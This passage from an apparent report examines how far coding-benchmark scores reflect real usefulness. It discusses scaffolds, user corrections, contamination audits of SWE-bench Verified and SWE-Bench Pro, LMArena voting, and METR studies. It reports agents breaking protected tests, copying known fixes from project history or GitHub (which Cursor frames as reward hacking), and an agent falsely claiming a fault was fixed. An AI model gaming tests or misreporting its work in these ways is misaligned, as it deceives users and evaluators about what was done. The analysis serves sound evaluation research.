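That ratio is hard to believe, because Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is very little for an agent that normally resends its history at every turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose counts are more comparable, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

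The study's account of how the scaffolds failed is more useful. Goose often stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands sometimes submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. A user would probably prefer a scaffold that stops to one that submits a wrong fix, but both count as failures in a success rate.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested longer work, in which an agent handles a series of requests in the same repository. It compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller scaffolds, using four models. No model had a higher success rate in a fuller scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of the series in the fuller scaffolds, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

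Scaffolds still matter when the model lacks something it needs, such as space in its context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's window to 20,480 tokens, so it could consider only a small part of a long session at once. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the scaffold made little difference.

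The Darwin Gödel Machine's large gain fits this pattern, since its first agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The 2026 products all provide such basic tools, and models have become better at working around missing ones. Scaffolds may therefore explain much of the early rise in agents' scores, but much less of the difference between recent models.

### Splitting a gain between model and scaffold

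New models and new scaffolds often arrive together, and people naturally ask how much of the improvement came from each. To answer, one has to test all four combinations. Zhang and colleagues did so when they put a newer Claude model into their original and final scaffolds:

| Model | Original scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

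If a company replaces both the old model and the old scaffold with the new ones, its score rises from 20.0% to 59.5%, a gain of 39.5 points. Changing the scaffold first adds 30 points, and changing the model then adds 9.5. Changing the model first lowers the score by one point, and changing the scaffold then adds 40.5.

The model's contribution is therefore either +9.5 or −1, depending on the order. The difference of 10.5 points is the interaction, the extra gain from having both changes together:

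59.5 − 50.0 − 19.0 + 20.0 = 10.5.

If the interaction were zero, both orders would give the same split. Here the newer model apparently benefited more from the better tools, and those extra points come from the combination. Averaging the two orders, a common convention, gives the scaffold 35.25 points and the model 4.25. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it splits the interaction equally without showing how much of it is due to each. With 200 tasks, the interaction could easily be several points larger or smaller.

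The same calculation gives a very different result for the 2026 products. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 20.5 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 27 in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 and 38. Going from the weakest combination to the strongest adds 17.5 tasks. The model accounts for 11 of them if the scaffold changes first and 16.5 if the model changes first. The model accounts for most of the gain in either order, even though DeepSeek's 6.5-task difference was the largest gap between scaffolds on the hard tasks.

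### The user as part of the system

In everyday use, the user also corrects the model. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The collection was first released in April 2026. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with an average of about 13 user prompts per session.

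In about 46% of turns in the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was still broken. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. In one case, the agent said it had fixed a fault, and the user replied with a screenshot showing the same fault. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

Most sessions still ended reasonably well: a language model rated 87.5% of them at 50 or more out of 100 for success. These ratings reflect what the agent and the user achieved together, so using them to measure the model alone would credit it with the users' work.

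About 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in users' saved changes, and users deleted most of the rest. The figure was 44% in the April release, but the mix of projects and agents also changed, so the difference doesn't measure how much the agents improved.

People may also make code more secure, which success ratings miss. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, compared with 0.15 when agent and user both wrote some. The two groups may have been working on different kinds of software, so this is only suggestive.

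Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label the pushback, and such labels contain errors. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool. Sessions that users abandoned without saving any code are often missing, which makes the agents look better than they were. A user may also push back because the agent misread a vague request, which isn't quite a reasoning failure.

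To compare models fairly, researchers need to test each one with the same user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, including some from *SWE-chat*. A language model played the original user, and after each of the agent's turns it either stayed silent or sent a message based on what the real user had wanted. Human judges who compared real and simulated conversations mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance.

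A separate model graded the final code against a fixed list of goals. The researchers also counted the simulated user's corrections, treating each hint as a fifth of a correction.

| Model | Success rate per run | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
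| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. This is evidence against the idea that better models only seem better because people help them more. However, the sample has only seven models, and the four in the middle of the ranking for corrections differ very little. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation weakens to about −0.81.

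The experiment doesn't measure how much the corrections helped, because every model received them. Their effect could be estimated by repeating the experiment with a simulated user who still makes new requests but never points out mistakes, and measuring how much each model's success rate drops.

### Whether the person supplies the reasoning

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that when a person keeps prompting a model until its answer is right, the model may only be guessing while the person, who knows what a right answer looks like, steers the guesses. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The credit for accuracy, he writes, "falls squarely on the human in the loop." In the Communications of the ACM version, he adds that people may steer the model without meaning to.

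He suggests asking who or what does the prompting, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or just tell the model to try again. The last question matters most for dividing the credit. Suppose the shop's owner answers every faulty fix with "wrong, try again". The model could have written the same series of fixes by assuming that each one was wrong. The owner adds only the knowledge of when to stop, which a good automatic test would provide just as well.

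If the owner instead writes that the last page is empty when there are exactly 100 items, the message contains the diagnosis, and the owner has done much of the reasoning. Many of the corrections in *SWE-chat* are like this. For example, one user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. For sessions like these, Kambhampati's argument seems right, and a successful outcome is poor evidence of what the model could do alone.

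If the argument is right, performance should collapse when nobody is there to help. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the person with a second model, which inspected a coding agent's work every few steps, more often after a serious mistake and less often when things were going well. It could offer advice or discard the agent's next step and make it choose again. On 300 GitHub issues, the agent solved 76 more with this help when using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 47 more when using another, Moatless. The runs used an average of 1.03 million tokens per task with mini-SWE-agent and 0.48 million with Moatless.

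A second model can correct an agent in place of a person, but it may be supplying reasoning that the agent's own model lacks. In a preliminary trial, the agent used GPT-5-mini and its supervisor used the stronger GPT-5.2. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed on its own, it solved 37 with a check every three steps and 22 with a check every 15 steps. It would probably have solved some of these on a rerun without supervision, and with supervision it also failed some tasks that it had previously solved.

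Liu and Han ran a stricter test that also removed the second model. The agent received a description of the problem and then worked alone, without internet access and without seeing the tests used to grade its fix. It could run the code and read the errors, but nobody told it whether its fix was right. The internet restriction was necessary because, in early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the human fix from GitHub 71% of the time.

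Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had expected to take a programmer at least an hour each. People wrote the problem descriptions, and the model may have seen some of the fixes in training. But no one guided its attempts, so human prompting can't explain these results.

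## Audits of coding benchmarks and ranking sites

Most of the coding scores so far come from SWE-bench and benchmarks modelled on it. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of these, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and recommended neither. The audits give mixed evidence that models had memorised the answers, though people often cite them as proof. Some of the flaws OpenAI found make scores too low, and a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it anyway.

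### How an issue becomes a test

SWE-bench consists of merged pull requests that resolved a GitHub issue and also changed the project's tests. Developers now turn the same kind of pull request into training exercises. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the maintainers' fix or their tests. After the model submits its own fix, the benchmark runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass. The second set already passed and should still pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In the online shop, the first set would include the search with 101 results, and the second might check that results still sort by price. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

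The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each issue, and in August 2024 published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Nearly half of the 500 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and half date from 2020 or earlier. These reviewers expected 91% of the 500 to take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix.

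The projects are public and a merged fix becomes part of the software, so a company that downloads Django to train a model also gets many of the benchmark answers, even without downloading the benchmark itself. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. More than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code.

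### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

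The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details that weren't in the issue. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that wasn't part of the issue. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, though it is sometimes quoted as the share of the whole benchmark that is broken. Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower share, 5% to 10%, the year before, after looking closely at 40 issues that none of the top five systems could solve. If no model could legitimately pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the slowdown may have been due more to the benchmark than to the models. However, OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail, so its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong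 fixes.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. Each model could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes, in some cases word for word. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected for each model.

One Django task combines a flawed test with a leaked answer. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A programmer who had never seen the later versions could write a good fix and still fail, but the model had an advantage because its training data included information about those versions.

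GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so even if the model solved all of them from memory, they account for only about six points of its score. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work and increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This may be true of the last few points near the top of the scale, but the audit doesn't establish it for the much larger earlier rise.

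### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Scale Labs published 731 of the tasks, all from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. It hoped that AI companies would therefore leave the code out of their training data. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups.

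Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% were broken. According to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), the audit appeared in July 2026, five months after OpenAI had recommended the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no successor.

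Others had found similar problems much earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, and described a check of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested work. A reader later reported an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The reader had raised this on the benchmark's GitHub page and got no answer. The benchmark's makers don't seem to have replied to OpenAI in public either. In October 2026, Scale Labs' page for the benchmark still described it as resistant to contamination and didn't mention the audit.

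Perhaps 18 of the 57 points in the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from elicitation, in this case giving a model more room to work. GPT-5 scored 23.3% under Scale Labs' original setup, and the current ranking lists the same model, set to reason at length, at 41.8%. Scale Labs has run some models with a cap on cost and a limit of 50 turns, and others with no cap on cost and a limit of 250 turns.

### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

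The table gives an example of each main type of flaw. The examples come from OpenAI's audits, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test demands an unstated detail | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions | Too low |
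| Test covers work nobody described | The pull request fixed three issues, and the model sees only one | Too low |
| Description contradicts the test | The description asks for one space, and the test expects two | Too low |
| Test requires a wrong answer | 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test for "is not one of" expects "false" | Too low |
| Test barely checks the work | Users should be able to register without an email address, but every test supplies one | Too high |
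| Answer is available | The model knows about `edit_only` from later versions of Django | Too high |

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, means 587 passes. OpenAI's reviewers considered only 482 to 531 tasks sound, so at least 56 of the passes, and possibly more than 105, were on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes. The agents judged weak tests to be the main fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in 69 (9.4%). On either count, that leaves at least 26 passes on tasks where the tests should have rejected many good solutions or the instructions were misleading. The model may have guessed the maintainers' habits from the surrounding code, remembered the fix, or found it.

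Some systems had access to the internet or to the project's later history while they worked, and they often found the known fix there. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study at Cursor in which an AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the history and most of the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

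Successful look-ups accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14. If the other passes were unaffected, the model solved about three quarters of the looked-up tasks on its own, so it hadn't needed most of the answers it copied. The difference between using an answer and needing it also matters for answers recalled from memory.

Look-ups can still distort comparisons between models, because newer models look up answers more often. On another version of SWE-bench, with several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under ordinary conditions but only 6.0 under strict ones, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Cursor sells a competing model and prefers its own private benchmark, but it reported the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

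Ganhotra complains that OpenAI never published a list of the tasks it considered broken. Without that list, other people can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. Companies have also begun to advertise results on internal benchmarks, which are harder to leak but impossible for outsiders to check. Even perfect tests wouldn't show whether maintainers would accept the code, a question that METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses.

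### How much of a score is memory

Remembering an answer raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 20% of a benchmark's tasks and always passes those. Memory adds 6 points to its score if it could have solved 70% of those tasks unaided, but 16 points if it could have solved only 20% of them. The share of fixes a model remembers is therefore not enough to work out how much memory adds to its score.

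Signs of recall can also be misleading on their own. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time in SWE-bench projects and up to 53% of the time in projects outside the benchmark, so much of this could be good guessing. Another study it cites found that about a third of successful fixes had the solution in the issue's text or comments. Brand and Denain don't count that as a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix.

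A better approach is to change the task so that memory helps less. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human judges first found signs of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model tested, and recall of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code, without changing what the program did or removing the bug.

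| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaking) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

All four models scored lower, but they kept between three quarters and nine tenths of their original scores. Renaming hurt performance the most, and more than 80% of the extra work went into navigating the code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same fix.

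This loss is an imprecise measure of leaked answers. It could partly reflect legitimate familiarity with the code, since someone who has worked on Django for years would also slow down if every name in it changed. It could also miss some leaked answers, since a model might recognise a famous bug despite the new names.

As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.3%) both with and without the disguise, which supports their view that the disguise removes familiarity rather than making tasks harder. But a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, which a sample this small could easily miss. The model scored much higher on the old tasks, but this could reflect memorisation or easier tasks, because nobody matched the two sets for difficulty.

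*BenchChecker* sorts tasks by whether the model could have seen the fix. It tests whether a model shows knowledge of a project's code, then checks whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. For most of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025, this left 174 tasks whose fixes the model had probably not seen. Scores on these tasks were 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the full set. On tasks expected to take one to four hours, scores were more than 20% lower for all ten systems.

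Part of the overall drop reflects the clean set's harder mix of tasks rather than memorization. Tasks of more than an hour make up 15% of the clean set but only 9% of the benchmark. The best system scored 78.8% on the benchmark and 74.7% on the clean set. Reweighting its clean-set results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty raises the second figure to 77.6%, which shrinks the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2. For the system with the largest drop, the same adjustment shrinks it from 8.3 points to 5.3. The result for the harder tasks is more worrying, but the clean set has only 25 of them.

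The most useful finding is probably that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025. If memorised answers had driven the rise in scores, the gap between leaked and clean tasks should have grown. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still tracked real improvement over that period. Their data don't cover models from 2026, and their method detects whether a fix was available, not whether the model remembered it.

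*SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark than *SWE-bench Verified*, was also checked for copying. It compared agents' successful refactorings (changes that tidy code without altering what it does) with the originals and found that they differed far more than they would have if the agents had recited the originals. But a model can still remember the idea of a fix and write it in its own way.

Private code protects best against contamination, since the answers were never public. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. GPT-5's gap is too large to be chance, though Claude's could be. Either gap might exist only because the private code, which comes from start-ups, is harder to work with.

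Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on tasks from companies' private code, with short instructions and changes that often span several services. In September 2026 the best system, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Again, these tasks are harder, so the gap between that score and 80% doesn't measure recall. Comparing models on the same tasks is more informative: GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra solved 33.8%, and neither could have found the answers in public training data. That suggests real progress between two models from one company, though the benchmark has only ten tasks, and Specific Labs both made and runs it.

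The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) classified 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as new features or bug fixes. In real developers' longer sessions, those two categories made up less than half of the messages. A model could get much better at explaining or reviewing code without its SWE-Bench Pro score changing.

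Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines benchmarks into one coding index. It dropped SWE-Bench Pro from the index in mid-June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's audit, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' history. The Decoder reports that with the replacement test, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The index has since changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now gives equal weight to three other benchmarks, one of which tests answers to questions about a codebase.

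### Rankings based on votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by tests that could leak. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model, and uses the resulting scores to rank the AI models. A high rank therefore means that people liked a model's answers, whatever their reasons.

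Style is one of the reasons. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, measured its effect in *Does style matter?* (2024). They added style to the model of how people vote:

log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + γ × (difference in style).

Here r is a model's score, and γ measures how much voters reward features such as length, headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. Adjusting for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up the ranking and moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini down. The adjustment is imperfect because answers are sometimes longer for a good reason.

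In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the published examples of its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd. LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

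In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one company. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best benefits from luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would shrink that error. LMArena disputed several of the study's figures and conclusions.

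The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with and without such data. Including it raised the model's win rate on a test that imitates the site's votes from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its score on a broad test of knowledge.

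Data on what people ask for and prefer doubled a score without making the model more knowledgeable, as the popular explanation predicts. But the score measured preference, and a friendly tone does not raise a model's SWE-bench score.

LMArena has since made the style-adjusted ranking its default. It also runs a separate ranking for web development, in which voters try out the finished pages, much as in *BigCodeArena*. Voters still notice only the faults they happen to trigger.

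## Studies of whether higher scores mean more useful work

A project's maintainers can notice faults that tests and voters miss, and they have good reason to look because they will have to maintain the code. Researchers have asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written fixes, and have timed programmers working with and without AI. OpenAI has estimated how many of its researchers' real tasks its agents finish. Such studies measure practical value more directly than benchmarks do, but they mostly compare whole products in use. The training, the scaffold and the user's skill can all change at once, so an improvement is hard to trace to one kind of feedback.

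### Whether maintainers would accept the code

For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

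The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, partly because maintainers differ in taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues. The maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21% of the issues, or about 31% after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24 percentage points and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would still be large, at about 18 to 30 points.

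Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a passing patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written. In the online shop, a fix that rounds the page count up correctly would pass every test, but a maintainer might still send it back if it repeats a calculation that the project already has a function for.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, although in many cases where its predecessor's patches had failed the tests, its own failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

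METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches in response to comments. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Training on human ratings might also help fix them. The study therefore shows how much a passing score can overstate usefulness when nobody reviews the work. It didn't measure how long a maintainer would need to fix a rejected patch.

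### A dispute over stalled progress

METR also fitted trend lines to the five models' results. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls this weak evidence that real usefulness is growing more slowly than scores.

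Some readers drew a stronger conclusion, that models had not become better programmers for over a year. One of them compared three trends by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its merge rate from the others. The average squared error was 0.0129 for a steadily rising line, 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024, and 0.0100 for a flat line. The two trends with the lowest error both imply no progress during 2025.

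Those figures correspond to typical errors of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so the three predictions were almost equally poor. The most accurate line also leaves out the large rise between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test that can't detect that rise is unlikely to detect a smaller one. With five models, the data fit a stall during 2025 about as well as they fit slow progress.

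These studies also end too early to show how later models performed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about two months before the time when, according to Karpathy, coding agents began to work, so its merge rate is not good evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

The best-known measurement of time saved with AI is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks from 16 developers' own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

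An hour's work therefore took about 71 minutes with AI, but developers felt it took about 48. The tools have changed since, but this misjudgment still matters, especially for companies that train on their users' reactions. If developers can misjudge whether a tool saves them time, their approval isn't reliable evidence that it does.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned against relying on them.

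| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect. The larger problem is that the estimates leave out some developers and tasks. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more willing to refuse.

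One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had nine tasks that take 2 hours either way and one such task, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer kept the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving would be zero.

Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

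That reading seems right, though the refusals only show that developers expected AI to help them. Developers in the first trial mistakenly expected the same. Time had also become harder to record because people worked on something else while an agent ran.

A trial like this comes closest to measuring what a company buying the tools wants to know. Even with perfect compliance, though, it couldn't have shown which kind of training produced the gain. Between the two trials, the models improved, many developers switched to agents such as Claude Code, and they gained practice with them. Separating the effect of better models from the other changes would require randomly giving the same developers an old model and a new one in the same scaffold.

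A later METR study, from November, found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The published version of the study is heavily redacted, so outsiders can check little of it. The estimate also isn't comparable with the percentage of time a programmer saves on tasks, because a shortage of computing power or a pending decision can hold up research even when people write code faster.

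### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A user's impression of the agents would therefore depend heavily on which kind of work they mostly delegated.

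These are real tasks that somebody wanted done, so they are better evidence of practical value than bug fixes from 2020. Counting only unaided successes also excludes the human help that Kambhampati worries about, at least after the researcher has written the request. Longer tasks still often needed such help earlier in the year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

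However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices can change the average success rate. If they delegated equal numbers of easier tasks, with a 79% success rate, and harder tasks, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate would be 52%. With three easier tasks for every harder one, it would be about 66%, even though the agents had not changed. Task choice can also lower the average, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. Repeating a fixed set of tasks each month would avoid both problems.

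The doubling from March to October is too large to dismiss and probably reflects better agents, but it doesn't show what made them better. New models, changes to the agents' software, researchers' growing skill at delegating, and spending could each have contributed. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, enough to pay for many retries. A company would have to compare that cost with the hours saved to judge what the work was worth.

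### The length of task that a model can finish

METR's other approach keeps the tasks fixed and measures them in human time. It pays skilled people to do each task, takes an average of their successful times, and gives the same task to a model six times. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter as long, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about three hours.

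The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model is usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third, but the tasks it always failed might need a better model.

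*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By early 2026, the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

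In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

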